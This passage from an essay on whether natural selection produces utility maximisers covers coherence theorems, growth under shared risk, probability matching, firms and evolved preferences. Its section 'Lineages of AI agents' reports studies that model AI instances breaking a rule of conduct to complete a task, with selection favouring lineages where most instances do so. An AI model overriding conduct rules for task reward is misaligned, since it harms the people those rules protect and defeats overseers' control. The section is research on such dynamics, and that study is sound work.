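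An agent can also avoid self-defeating choices without satisfying completeness. Suppose a bird cannot rank a nest site in a hedge, which is close to food, against one on a cliff, which is safe from foxes. It prefers a lined nest in the hedge to a bare one there, but ranks neither against the cliff. If it moves freely between unranked sites, it could go from the lined nest to the cliff and then to the bare nest, ending up worse off. It can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one it has already given up. This rule requires memory but not an exchange rate between food and safety, and without such a rate no single utility function fits the bird's choices.

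Wentworth counts a related result among his selection theorems. An agent with internal state, such as a memory, can avoid domination by acting like a committee whose members have different utility functions. The committee accepts a change only if it leaves no member worse off. Wentworth got the idea when he tried and failed to apply the coherence theorems to financial markets.

But committees with vetoes miss opportunities. Suppose one change would bring the bird 3 units of food but take away 1 unit of safety, and a later one would bring 3 units of safety but take away 1 unit of food. A committee that vetoes both gains nothing, while accepting both would give the bird 2 units of each. A committee that expects such pairs does better if it agrees on an exchange rate between food and safety in advance, and a fixed rate gives it a single utility function. So where such pairs are common, selection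 may push towards completeness because agents without it miss these gains, even if nothing exploits them.

A harder problem is what the utility function is *over*. The circling crab looks wasteful only if we assume it cares about which shell it has. We could equally say that it likes changing shells, and that its choices maximise the number of changes. If utility may depend on whole histories, some utility function fits any behaviour, even a bottle cap's. A commenter who summarised *Selection Theorems* for an AI alignment newsletter concluded that a coherence argument therefore needs an extra assumption, for example that there is some resource the agent does not value for its own sake. For the crab, that resource might be energy. The theorems themselves take the outcomes of bets as given. AI researchers often define utility over states of the world instead, and Wentworth suggests that human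 goals are about things in people's models of the world.

An agent can also have consistent preferences that don't serve its fitness, like the rat that consistently ranks saccharin first. A crab that consistently prefers shells that are too small may do worse than one whose preferences cycle among three good shells. Selection favours consistency only to the extent that inconsistent choices reduce the agent's reproductive success.

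### Growth when members share a risk

The argument is more definite when the outcomes are numbers of offspring, because selection then ranks the gambles directly. Suppose a type of organism normally replaces itself exactly, and a new behaviour multiplies its number of offspring by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, an average of 1.05.

If each member has its own luck, for instance in finding a good burrow, about half of a large lineage does well each generation, and the lineage grows by close to 5%. If luck depends on the weather, all members do well or badly together. One good year and one bad year then multiply the lineage by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or about 0.949 per generation. After fifty good years and fifty bad ones, only 0.5% of the original number is left.

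The average lineage size after 100 generations, taken over all possible histories, is still 1.05^100 times the starting size, or about 131 times, because a few very lucky histories produce enormous lineages. But in about 86% of histories the lineage ends up smaller than it started.

The logarithm comes from the fact that growth multiplies. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the factors by which a lineage grows in successive generations. After n generations its size is

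Nₙ = N₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ,

and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln Nₙ = ln N₀ + ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln Rₙ.

If the generations are independent, the law of large numbers applies to this sum, so (ln Nₙ − ln N₀)/n approaches the expected value of ln R. In the long run, the type with the highest expected logarithm almost surely outgrows the others. This value is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.053, for the type that gambles on the weather and ln 1 = 0 for the type that never gambles, so the type that never gambles takes over. Selection thus favours individuals that choose as if their utility were the logarithm of their number of offspring when all members of a type share each outcome, and the number itself when members' outcomes are independent.

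How much of an animal's reproduction depends on the gamble matters as well. Fan and colleagues model this with a weight w between 0 and 1, which they call the intensity of selection. An individual that starts with an endowment of 1 leaves

(1 − w) + w × reward

offspring. With shared rewards of 1.5 and 0.6, a good year multiplies the lineage by 1 + 0.5w and a bad year by 1 − 0.4w. The product of the two is above 1 as long as w is below one half. So selection favours taking this gamble when it affects less than half of an individual's reproduction and refusing it when it affects more. For very small w, individuals should simply take whichever option has the higher average.

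Fan and colleagues also use the model to explain the answers to Kahneman and Tversky's two questions. They suggest that in people, w has become how much attention someone gives to a risk. A person with $14,000 would answer like the majority if w were above 0.843 for the first question and below it for the second. But for any single value of w, the model gives answers that satisfy independence. So the explanation depends on attention changing between the questions, and they infer that change from the answers instead of measuring it.

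Most real risks are partly shared. To calculate a lineage's growth rate under such risks, average the number of offspring across its members in each state of the environment, take the logarithm, and then average over the states. The economist Arthur Robson pointed out in 1996 that selection therefore favours individuals who take separate risks more readily than shared ones with the same odds. This is a problem for the simple picture of an animal with a utility function over its own number of offspring, because selection can favour one of two gambles that are identical for the individual, depending on what happens to its relatives.

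### Dividing a lineage between two actions

In 2011 Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model in which sharing a risk has an even stronger effect. Every member of a lineage chooses one of two actions, and the environment then turns out to be in state A or state B for all of them. Suppose state A has probability 0.75. A member leaves 3 offspring if its action matches the state and none otherwise.

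An individual that always chooses A has an expected 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring. If 75% of a lineage's members choose A and 25% choose B, a random member matches the state with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 and has an expected 1.875 offspring. Yet a lineage that always chooses A dies out the first time state B occurs. After ten generations, it has an average of about 3,300 descendants per founder, but a 94% chance of having none.

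To find the best division, let f be the share of members that choose A. The lineage grows by a factor of 3f in state A and 3(1 − f) in state B, so its expected logarithmic growth is

ln 3 + 0.75 ln f + 0.25 ln(1 − f).

The slope is zero where 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.75. The long-run growth factor is then 3 × 0.75^0.75 × 0.25^0.25, or about 1.71, compared with 1.5 for an even split and about 1.56 for a 90/10 split. Economists and psychologists call the best division *probability matching*, because the share of members that choose each action equals that action's probability of success.

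A member that picks A with a 75% chance does not look like an expected utility maximiser. Someone who prefers A to B and meets the independence condition must also prefer A to any mixture of the two, and so could never prefer to toss a weighted coin to choose between them. However, the behaviour does maximise the lineage's expected logarithmic growth.

We can also describe the individual members as maximising the quantity in Grafen's optimisation problem, expected fitness relative to the population average. When 75% of a population chooses A, the average number of offspring is 2.25 in state A and 0.75 in state B. Choosing A therefore brings 3/2.25 = 1.33 times the average with probability 0.75, and choosing B brings 3/0.75 = 4 times the average with probability 0.25. Either choice has an expected value of 1, so a member that maximises its expected share of the next generation is indifferent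 between them and loses nothing by tossing the coin. If too few members chose B, B would become the better choice. The drawback of this description is that an individual's utility depends on what everyone else is doing.

### Lineages of AI agents

Two drafts from November 2026 apply the model to AI agents. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) treat a lineage as all the running instances of an AI model, or as its successive versions. When the task conflicts with a rule of conduct, each instance either completes the task or follows the rule. In every generation, the environment rewards one of these two actions, the same one for all instances. Each instance that took the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none.

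Most of the results are theorems about this idealised process. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time and conduct the other 20%, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 80% of instances do the task, although each instance would earn reward more often by always doing it (80% instead of 68%). A test environment that rewards only task completion favours a lineage that always completes the task, and that lineage dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct.

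The figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the rewarded action is the same for all instances in only half of the generations, and each instance is judged independently in the rest, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%. If every judgement is independent, always doing the task is best. The best share also rises, to 89%, if instances that break a rule keep a tenth of their copies.

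Brennan and colleagues also compare two ways of weighing the task against the rule. An agent with fixed weights scores each action by adding the value of the task and the value of good conduct, and picks the higher-scoring action more often. If the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task makes a violation almost certain, even in situations where people never reward one. An agent that counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation comes to match those frequencies in its own choices. Brennan and colleagues note that the counting agent can also compute its choice from one score for each action, so the comparison is not an argument against utility functions as such.

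They also prove that selection can imitate learning. Suppose a population starts with many lineages, each with a fixed share of instances that do the task, and these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each generation changes how common each lineage is. After three generations that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, the average share is (1 + 3)/(2 + 4), or two thirds. A Bayesian learner who began with no opinion about how often the task is rewarded would reach the same estimate after seeing those four generations. No lineage learns anything, but the population behaves as if it were updating a probability on evidence.

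The experiments trained small neural networks in a simulated environment of 144 situations. Some networks learned to predict which action the environment would reward, and kept training on their whole history. These came very close to probability matching. Others learned by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that were rewarded. They moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, which is best for a single instance. In the model, this lost them at least 1.1 nats of growth per generation, so a lineage of them would grow each generation by at most about a third of the best possible factor. The loss was still increasing. A theorem about which lineages survive copying does not predict what an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will produce. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on a language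 model, but have not run it.

The other draft, Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), contains theorems and simulations but no trained agents. They study how fast a population adjusts after the probability of state A changes from 0.4 to 0.6, when one individual in 10,000 already has the right mix. In their simulations, selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss in growth. If parents also learn and pass on what they have learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, it takes about 22 generations. If agents also try out a variant of themselves each generation before learning, it takes about 6.

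In one of their theorems, a faulty evaluator scores these self-improving agents by how close they are to the wrong mix. The agents settle on that mix, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection still acts on real outcomes, so a lineage with the right mix eventually takes over, provided there is one. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a population whose faulty target is 0.5 instead of 0.6 halves its remaining loss about every 17 generations in the long run. If the target is 0.59, halving takes about 1,700 generations. Small errors in the evaluator thus reduce growth only slightly per generation, but selection takes a very long time to remove them.

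### Foragers whose choices go in a circle

In 2007 Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued that a foraging animal can maximise its fitness and still appear to violate transitivity. The best choice depends on the animal's energy reserves, which depend in turn on the options it has had.

An invented example shows how choices can form a circle. A vole needs 24 units of food in a 12-hour day and otherwise wants to avoid predators. Its burrow is perfectly safe but has no food. A poor patch yields 3 units an hour. A rich patch yields 6 and is slightly safer than the poor one, though still dangerous. With the burrow and the poor patch available, the vole must spend 8 hours in the patch and can spend 4 in the burrow. With the burrow and the rich patch, it needs only 4 hours in the patch and spends the other 8 in the burrow. With the burrow blocked and both patches open, it spends all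 12 hours in the rich patch.

An observer who infers preference from time spent in each place would conclude that the vole prefers the poor patch to the burrow, the burrow to the rich patch, and the rich patch to the poor patch. Yet each day the vole divides its time in the safest way that provides enough food. Its preferences over whole days are consistent, so a trader who offered it whole days could not lead it through a cycle of trades that left it worse off.

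Circular choices therefore don't show that selection has failed to produce a maximiser, because the experimenter may have described the options too narrowly. But an experimenter who can always redescribe the options can make any animal's choices look consistent, which makes it hard to infer a utility function from them. Redescribing the vole's options is justified because its need for food and its danger from predators can be measured separately from its choices.

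### Firms and investors

Economists have long applied the argument from selection to firms. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists can reasonably treat firms as profit maximisers, whatever their managers are thinking, because firms that behave very differently tend to lose resources and disappear.

In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that selection can work against firms that maximise profit. In their model, a firm's earnings fluctuate, and its owners want the largest possible total of dividends, valuing a dollar now more than a dollar later. The owners' best policy is to take out any cash above a certain level. The firm's reserve can then never grow past that level, and a run of bad years eventually uses it up. Profit maximisers in this sense are certain to fail, while firms that keep more of their earnings have some chance of lasting for ever.

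Suppose a firm gains one unit of cash with probability 0.6 each year and loses one with probability 0.4. If the owners never let the reserve exceed three units, three bad years in a row will always finish the firm, and such a run will eventually occur. If they start with three units and take nothing out, the chance that the firm ever fails is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. Among firms founded at the same time, nearly all the survivors will eventually be those run by someone who did not maximise profit. Their owners may well be poorer for it, since they never take the money out. Selection on the survival of firms and selection on the wealth of owners are different processes, and Friedman's argument shifts from one to the other.

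In a 1992 paper on selection on wealth, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that if all investors save the same fraction of their wealth, an investor with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs ends up with nearly all of it. As with lineages, this happens because wealth multiplies and investors share the market's ups and downs. An investor who perfectly maximises the expected value of a different utility function can still lose almost everything to the logarithmic investor.

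In 2006 they let investors decide how much to save, and assumed that everyone can buy insurance against every possible event and that the economy's total resources stay within limits. Attitudes to risk then no longer affect who survives. What counts is patience and the accuracy of beliefs. An investor's long-run success depends on

ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs,

where a patient investor has a discount factor close to 1, and the error is the same logarithmic measure that gives the growth lost through a wrong mix of actions. Suppose an event has a probability of 50% each year. An investor who puts it at 60% has an error of about 0.02. If her discount factor is 0.98, she will still drive out an investor with perfect beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95, because her advantage in patience is worth about 0.03. Where some kinds of insurance are missing, even this rule can fail, and investors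 with worse beliefs may survive.

None of these results implies that surviving firms pursue money above all else. A firm that covers its costs can survive indefinitely, and many grocers and restaurants have operated on thin margins for decades. A textbook profit maximiser sets its price where the revenue from one more sale equals the cost of producing it, but many real firms add a fixed percentage to their costs, partly because they don't know how demand would respond to a different price. Growing markets also create new ways to make a living, much as forests made room for nesting birds and for fungi that rot wood. Customers decide what earns money, so what a market selects for changes with what they want.

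Competition restricts firms more tightly where they sell the same thing to the same people. If one bakery cuts the cost of making bread by a tenth, its neighbours must do the same or close. But this restricts only what the bakers do. One may bake for money and another for love of bread, and if both charge the same price for the same loaf, competition affects them equally.

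## What utility function evolves when agents affect one another?

Motives begin to matter to selection when other people can see them and respond. If everyone knows that a shopkeeper enjoys price wars, perhaps nobody will open a shop next door.

Economists study such cases with the *indirect evolutionary approach*, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, individuals may have any preferences, and they choose what best satisfies them, given what others do. Their choices determine their payoffs, which represent fitness, or profit in a market. Preferences that bring higher payoffs spread by inheritance, upbringing or imitation. Modellers usually assume that behaviour reaches a Nash equilibrium long before the mix of preferences changes much. They can then ask whether selection on payoffs produces individuals who want to maximise payoffs.

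### A firm with the wrong goal

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and each decide how much to produce. If their total output is Q, the price is 1 − Q. A firm that maximises profit produces

(1 − rival's output) / 2.

Two such firms produce one third each, the price is one third, and each earns 1/9, or 0.111.

Now suppose the manager of one firm values each unit sold at 0.25 more than its price. Her best output is (1.25 − rival's output) / 2. If the rival knows this, it expects her to produce a lot and cuts its own output. The two outputs are best replies to each other when she produces 0.5 and the rival produces 0.25. The price is then 0.25, and the rival earns 0.0625. Her firm earns 0.125, which is more than it would have earned if she had aimed only to maximise profit.

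If the rival cannot know what she wants, it keeps producing one third. She then produces 0.458, the price falls to 0.208, and her firm earns 0.095. That is more than the rival's 0.069, but it doesn't help her in a large population, where most profit maximisers face one another and earn 0.111. If these two firms were the whole population, selection would favour hers because its extra output reduces the rival's profit more than its own.

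The preference must also be hard to fake. A profit maximiser who convinced the rival that she loved selling could produce 0.375 against the rival's 0.25 and earn 0.141, which is more than someone who really loves selling earns. If anyone could bluff freely, rivals would soon stop believing such claims. A firm's owner can make the claim credible by hiring a manager on a public contract that rewards sales as well as profit.

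### Why a small bias usually pays

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, prove that the duopoly is typical. They consider games with continuous choices, such as how much to produce, and add a bias of adjustable size to a player's true payoff. The bias could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or almost anything else. For almost every combination of game and bias, a player with some non-zero amount of the bias earns more than an unbiased player if the opponents can see the bias. In these cases, selection for higher payoffs never leads to a population made up only of payoff maximisers.

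The proof compares two effects of a small bias. One is that the player no longer chooses the best action. Near the best action the payoff curve is flat, so a small mistake costs almost nothing. The other is that opponents change what they do, and this effect is proportional to the bias. In the duopoly, a manager who overvalues each unit by t earns

- 1/9 − t²/4 if the rival does not respond, and
- 1/9 + t/9 − 2t²/9 if it does.

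With t = 0.01, the mistake alone costs 0.000025, but with the rival's response the firm gains about 0.0011 overall.

The theorem does not determine which bias will evolve, because that depends on the game. If a little altruism helps in one game, a little spite would do harm there, but the reverse may be true in another. The theorem also doesn't cover equilibria where players are already at the limit of what they can do, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which both are certain to defect, because a small bias there may not change anyone's behaviour.

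When both firms can evolve a bias, each firm's best bias is (1 − s)/4, where s is its rival's bias, so both settle at 0.2. Each firm then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08. Selection for profit therefore leaves both firms earning less than if both had simply maximised profit, much as competition for light left every tree with fewer offspring than the bushes had.

The same bias can also make both players better off. Heifetz and colleagues use a family of games in which a player's return is (1 − b × other's effort − own effort) × own effort. The duopoly is the limiting case b = 1. If b is −0.5, each player's effort raises the other's return, as it might between business partners. Selection then leads both to overvalue their own effort by about 0.09. Each works harder than in an unbiased pair and earns 0.463 instead of 0.444.

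### When preferences are hidden

Suppose a rival recognises a manager's bias only some of the time and otherwise produces one third, and the manager knows which case she is in. A bias of 0.25 then raises profit only if the rival recognises it in more than about 53% of encounters. Smaller biases can raise profit with less frequent recognition. If the rival recognises the bias in a tenth of encounters, the best bias is about 0.022, and it raises profit by about 0.1%. Heifetz and colleagues likewise find that biases survive in their example when players see one another's preferences with limited error, or when bigger lies about preferences lower the liar's payoff more. They did not prove this for games in general because games with hidden preferences are technically difficult to analyse.

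Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the two extremes in 2007, for games with finitely many actions and random pairing. If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, only efficient behaviour can survive, meaning that it gives the highest payoff two players can get by using the same strategy. If nobody can see anyone else's preferences, the surviving behaviour is what payoff maximisers would do.

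A prisoner's dilemma shows why. Two cooperators get 5 each and two defectors get 3 each. If one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 7. Suppose a few mutants enter a population of defectors, and these mutants like to cooperate with cooperators but prefer to defect against defectors. If preferences are visible, the mutants can get 3 by defecting against the residents, like everyone else, and 5 by cooperating with one another, so they spread. If preferences are hidden, a mutant who cooperates almost always faces a defector and gets 2.

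The mutants may not need to recognise one another often. If they recognise one another and cooperate in one meeting out of a hundred, and defect in the rest, they never earn less than the residents and occasionally earn more. Dekel and colleagues found that even a very rare signal can upset an otherwise stable equilibrium if it fully reveals the other player's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this does not hold for a signal that reveals almost nothing, however often players receive it. While mutants are rare, a faint hint that somebody is a mutant is nearly always wrong, so a mutant who acts on it usually cooperates with a defector.

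When preferences are hidden, selection for payoff-maximising behaviour also depends on players having reasonable expectations about one another. In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) simulated players who meet in thousands of random two-action games. Some have no idea what the other player will do, so they choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the first action pays 9 or 2, depending on the other player, and the second always pays 3. A cautious player who looks at payoffs takes the 3. One who looks at *regret*, the shortfall from the best payoff available against the other player's action, chooses the first action, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 6 for the second. Galeazzi and Franke prove that, among players with no expectations, the regret type is the only stable one of the four they consider.

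This result counts more against extreme caution than against payoff maximisation. In a game with two actions, minimising the largest regret leads to the same choice as maximising expected payoff while treating the other player's actions as equally likely. In the example, the gamble has an expected payoff of 5.5. The simulations show tiny differences between these two kinds of player, but I would not draw any conclusions from them.

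### Meeting one's own kind

So far, we have assumed that pairs form at random. Many real encounters are between relatives, neighbours or people who grew up with the same customs, so an individual with a rare trait meets others with that trait more often than chance would predict. Alger and Weibull (2013) ask in *Homo Moralis* which preferences evolve when pairing is non-random in this way and nobody can see anyone else's preferences.

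They measure how often like meets like with a number k. If a mutant type is very rare, k is the chance that one mutant's partner is another mutant. It is 0 under random pairing and 1/2 between siblings. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from using strategy x against strategy y. The utility function that evolves is

(1 − k) π(x, y) + k π(x, x).

The first term is the individual's own payoff. The second is the payoff the individual would get if the other player used the same strategy. Alger and Weibull call this second term a moral goal, after Kant's rule that people should act as they could want everyone to act.

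Suppose the residents play y and a few mutants play x. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − k and another mutant with probability k, so its average payoff is the expression above. If the residents choose the strategy that maximises this expression, no mutant can do better by playing something else.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the expression leads to defection for k up to 1/4 and to cooperation from k = 2/3 upwards. In between, individuals cooperate with probability

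(4k − 1) / (1 + k).

Siblings, with k = 1/2, should therefore cooperate two thirds of the time, which earns them 4.56 on average. Rare mutants who always defect or always cooperate do worse. A mutant who always defects gets 5.67 against the residents and 3 against its own kind, an average of 4.33. A mutant who always cooperates gets 4 against the residents and 5 against its own kind, an average of 4.5.

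The limits of 1/4 and 2/3 follow from Hamilton's rule, with k in place of relatedness. Among defectors, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 (from 3 to 2) and raises its partner's by 4 (from 3 to 7), so it is worthwhile when 4k > 1. Among cooperators, it lowers the agent's payoff by 2 (from 7 to 5) and raises the partner's by 3 (from 2 to 5), so it is worthwhile when 3k > 2.

Siblings should also fight less. In Grafen's version of the hawk–dove game, when pairs form at random, half the population play hawk and the average number of offspring is 5.6. Under Alger and Weibull's formula with k = 1/2, individuals play hawk only one time in six, and the average rises to 6.2.

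Under random pairing, k is 0 and the moral term disappears, which agrees with the result for hidden preferences. When k is positive, selfish individuals lose out in any game where they behave differently from moral ones. But selection cannot remove them where both types behave the same way. In this prisoner's dilemma, both defect if k is 0.2. When individuals choose alone, for instance how deep to dig a well, both types do what is best for themselves.

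Alger and Weibull also show that when each type has a single best reply, selection on fixed strategies leads to the same behaviour as selection on preferences. Their moral utility function is therefore an as-if utility function. An animal with no idea of morality could behave the same way by following an inherited rule about how often to share.

### Neighbours who are also competitors

In that model, k was fixed in advance, but in a real population the chance of meeting one's own kind may depend on how that kind behaves. For example, a family that helps its neighbours may fill the neighbourhood with its own descendants, who then have more relatives to help.

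Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, study a population divided into local patches. Individuals interact within their patch, possibly over many moves, and the payoffs affect how well they reproduce. Lehmann and colleagues look for population states that no rare mutant can invade. They judge a mutant by its *invasion fitness*, a measure of how its whole lineage fares over many generations. In a state that no mutant can invade, the resident type has the highest invasion fitness available, so selection maximises invasion fitness at the level of the gene.

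They then ask whether each individual in such a state behaves as if it were maximising some goal, and find no simple goal that works in general. A conventional goal function gives fixed weights to an individual's own payoff and to the payoffs of others. But the right weights depend on how many of the individual's neighbours share its genes, which depends partly on how its lineage behaved in the past. No fixed weights can therefore be right for every way the lineage might behave.

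A goal does emerge when selection is weak, meaning that the interactions have only a small effect on reproduction. The mix of relatives in a patch is then almost the same as it would be without that effect, so the weights can be treated as constants. Individuals behave as if they cared about their own payoff, what the group would get if everyone did the same, and doing better than their neighbours.

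A simplified case with two neighbours shows where these three concerns come from. Let r be the chance that the neighbour shares the individual's type, and let a be the loss to one individual for each unit that the other gains, because their offspring compete for the same places. A rare type that plays x among residents who play y does best by maximising

(1 − r)(1 − a) π(x, y) + r(1 − a) π(x, x) + (1 − r) a [π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

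The first term is self-interest. The second is group interest, the same quantity as Alger and Weibull's moral goal. The last is local rivalry.

Rivalry can cancel the effect of relatedness. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 1/2, selection favours occasional cooperation among defectors if a is 0.2 but not if a is 0.3. In 1992 the biologist Peter Taylor showed that the two effects cancel exactly in a simple population where offspring rarely move away. Staying at home surrounds an individual with relatives, but those relatives also compete with one another for space, so living among kin is not enough to make helpfulness evolve.

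### Choosing a partner

People and many animals also choose whom they deal with. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) model a population in which everyone pairs up, and any two individuals can leave their partners for each other if both would gain. Partners can toss a coin to decide who plays which role, but each must be willing to play the role that comes up.

One of their games shows how selfish preferences can fail. Each player chooses between a generous action and a grasping one. If only one is generous, that player gets 2 and the other gets 8, and their total of 10 is the highest possible. If both are grasping, they get 3 each. Players who tossed a coin for the roles would average 5 each, but selfish players can't keep to this arrangement, because whoever lost the toss would choose the grasping action to get 3 instead of 2. Selfish pairs therefore get 3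 each, less than the average of 5 for pairs who can keep to the arrangement.

Someone who cares equally about both payoffs would accept the generous role, but would also accept any other division of the 10, including one in which a partner of another type always takes the 8. Suppose half of these efficient individuals are in such pairs and get 2 each, while the rest share equally with their own kind and get 5 each. Efficient individuals then average 3.5, and none of them leaves their partner, because the pair's total cannot get any higher.

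Giving the partner's payoff a smaller weight than one's own does not solve the problem in general. A weight of 0.3 is enough here to make the loser of the coin toss keep the agreement, since 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 is more than 3 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.9. But for every fixed weight between 0 and 1, Wang and Wu can construct another game in which people with that weight fall behind.

Two less familiar types do at least as well as any competitor in every game, if everyone can see everyone else's preferences:

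- The *morally constrained selfish* type values its own payoff, but only when the pair's total is as high as possible. Otherwise its utility is zero.
- The *parochial efficient* type values the pair's total, but only when the partner is of its own type. With anyone else its utility is zero.

In the example, two morally constrained individuals who were each getting less than 5 would leave their partners, pair up and toss a coin for the roles. The type therefore averages at least 5, and since no pair can make more than 10, no competing type can average more than 5. Parochial individuals reach the same average by pairing only with one another. One of them may get 2, but the other 8 goes to a partner of the same type.

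The morally constrained type can lose this advantage when preferences are hidden. A morally constrained individual takes a risk by leaving a bad partner, because the new one may be of another type and break the agreement, which would reduce the individual's utility to zero. Parochial individuals don't have this problem, because a partner of another type is worth nothing to them however it behaves, so it cannot remove the gain they expect from finding one of their own. In Wang and Wu's model, everyone carries a public label, which may reveal their type fully, partly or not at all. In every stable outcome, people pair with others who share their label, and wherever a label might include parochial individuals, its pairs reach the highest possible total. Parochial individuals therefore earn at least as much on average as any competing type, even where one label covers both types.

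In the model, finding a new partner takes no time or effort. If the search did take time or effort, a parochial individual that spent a whole breeding season looking for another of its kind could easily leave fewer offspring than a selfish one that took the first available partner.

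## Why would selection instil proxy goals and not the goal of fitness?

An animal that lives alone has nobody to influence with its preferences, but it may still leave more offspring if it pursues something other than fitness. The simplest reason is that an individual learns very little about its own fitness.

### What one lifetime can reveal

Imagine a species of bird in which some individuals nest in hedges and others in trees. Tree-nesters raise 2.1 surviving offspring on average and hedge-nesters 2.0, and luck gives both numbers a standard deviation of 1.5. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n results each has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A true difference of d therefore amounts to two standard errors when

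n = 8σ² / d².

Here n is 8 × 2.25 / 0.01, so telling the two habits apart takes about 1,800 lifetimes in hedges and another 1,800 in trees. A bird has only one lifetime, and its final score comes too late for it to use.

In one generation of 10,000 birds, 5,000 nest in hedges and 5,000 in trees. No bird collects the results of these lifetimes, but if offspring inherit their parents' nesting habit, the tree-nesters' share rises from 50% to about 51.2% in the next generation. Tree-nesters who start at 1% of the population reach 99% in about 190 generations.

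Birds can learn much faster about food. Suppose one feeding place yields 105 calories a visit and another 100, with a standard deviation of 15. The same formula gives 72 visits to each place, which a bird can manage in a season. A bird that wants calories can therefore learn which place is better, but one that wants only descendants also needs to know how calories affect the number of its descendants, which it can hardly learn from its own life. For these birds, calories are a *proxy goal*, an internal goal that was associated with a high score on the selection criterion in past environments but is not that criterion.

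An animal also can't learn to avoid a deadly berry by eating it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, uses the psychologist Donald T. Campbell's term *vicarious selector* for a mechanism that stands in for natural selection in such cases. For example, a bitter taste makes the animal spit out the berry before the poison can kill it. This aversion evolved over many generations because animals without it were more likely to die of poisoning.

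Selection can build up evidence in this way only about things that stay the same for long enough. If the better site switched between hedges and trees every twenty generations, neither habit would have time to take over. So, on this argument, we should expect organisms to inherit goals for what is stable, such as the value of calories, and to learn individually about what changes, such as where to find them.

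### Inherited values and individual beliefs

In 2001 Arthur Robson asked why selection would produce utility functions when it could produce fixed responses to familiar choices. In his model, individuals choose between gambles whose outcomes are familiar but whose odds may be new. A fixed response works only for gambles that the individual's ancestors met often. An individual that inherits a value for each outcome, and learns the odds from experience, can handle unfamiliar gambles too. It also needs to inherit much less, since five outcomes require only five values, whereas a fixed response to every pair among a hundred gambles would take 4,950 instructions.

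Robson assumes that the relationship between each outcome and the number of offspring stays the same, and that individuals can sample the gambles often enough to learn the odds. Under these assumptions, the values that evolve match the average number of offspring each outcome brings, so the individual maximises expected fitness without having to represent fitness.

This still leaves open why an individual should value food for its own sake, when it could value descendants and treat food as a means to them. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argued in 2006 that a taste for eating can make up for some of the errors in an individual's beliefs about causes. An individual that understood perfectly how the world works would do strictly better by valuing only descendants.

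An invented case illustrates both possibilities. An animal encounters many kinds of fruit. Eating a kind adds 0.1 to its lifetime number of offspring in nine cases out of ten and subtracts 0.1 in the rest. The animal estimates the effect of each kind with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.2. If it values only offspring and trusts its estimates, it accepts 69% of the good kinds and 31% of the bad ones, and gains an average of 0.06 offspring per kind. If it also has a taste for fruit that counts as much as 0.3 offspring, it eats anything it estimates at better than −0.3. It then accepts 98% of the good kinds and 84% of the bad ones, and gains 0.08. If it knew every effect exactly, it would gain 0.09 without the taste and only 0.08 with it, because the taste would make it eat the bad fruit as well.

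Here the taste for fruit serves the same function as a belief. An animal born knowing that most fruit is good could discount its own discouraging estimates, and would do about as well without the taste. The argument therefore also needs the premise that selection can adjust an animal's tastes more easily than it can correct its beliefs.

### Happiness on a limited scale

In the same 2001 paper, Robson also considered individuals whose utility has a highest and lowest possible value and who, unlike those discussed so far, cannot tell two close values apart. Selection then favours a utility function that is steep where most choices fall and flat elsewhere.

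Suppose an animal can distinguish ten levels of utility. It visits berry patches that hold from 0 to 100 berries, but nine in ten hold fewer than ten. If each level covers a range of ten berries, two patches picked at random share a level 81% of the time, and the animal then has to guess between them. If nine levels divide the range below ten berries and the last covers everything above it, two patches share a level only about 10% of the time. But in a valley where every patch holds at least fifty berries, an animal with the second set of levels would put every patch on the top level and could not choose between them.

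In 2007 Luis Rayo and Gary Becker modelled happiness as a signal that ranks actions. They assume that the best action depends on circumstances too varied for selection to hard-wire. They also assume that happiness is bounded and that an individual can't tell actions apart if their expected happiness is nearly equal. In the simplest version, the happiness function that selection favours has only two levels, one for results above a benchmark and one for results below it. The benchmark is the average result of the best action, and it changes with the circumstances.

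Suppose a hunter's best method brings 50 units of meat on average and the second-best brings 48, each with normally distributed luck and a standard deviation of 10. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no meat to 1 at 100 units, the methods have an expected happiness of 0.50 and 0.48. If happiness is instead 1 above a benchmark of 50 units and 0 below it, the figures are 0.50 and 0.42, so the gap is four times as wide. In a richer season, the methods bring 80 and 78 units. The old benchmark now barely distinguishes them, since both beat it more than 99% of the time. Moving it to 80 restores the gap, but a catch of 75, which would have delighted the hunter before, is now a disappointment.

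With the best method, the hunter's average happiness is 0.5 in both seasons, although one season has far more meat. On this account, happiness helps an animal choose between currently available actions but is a poor guide to how well the animal is doing overall.

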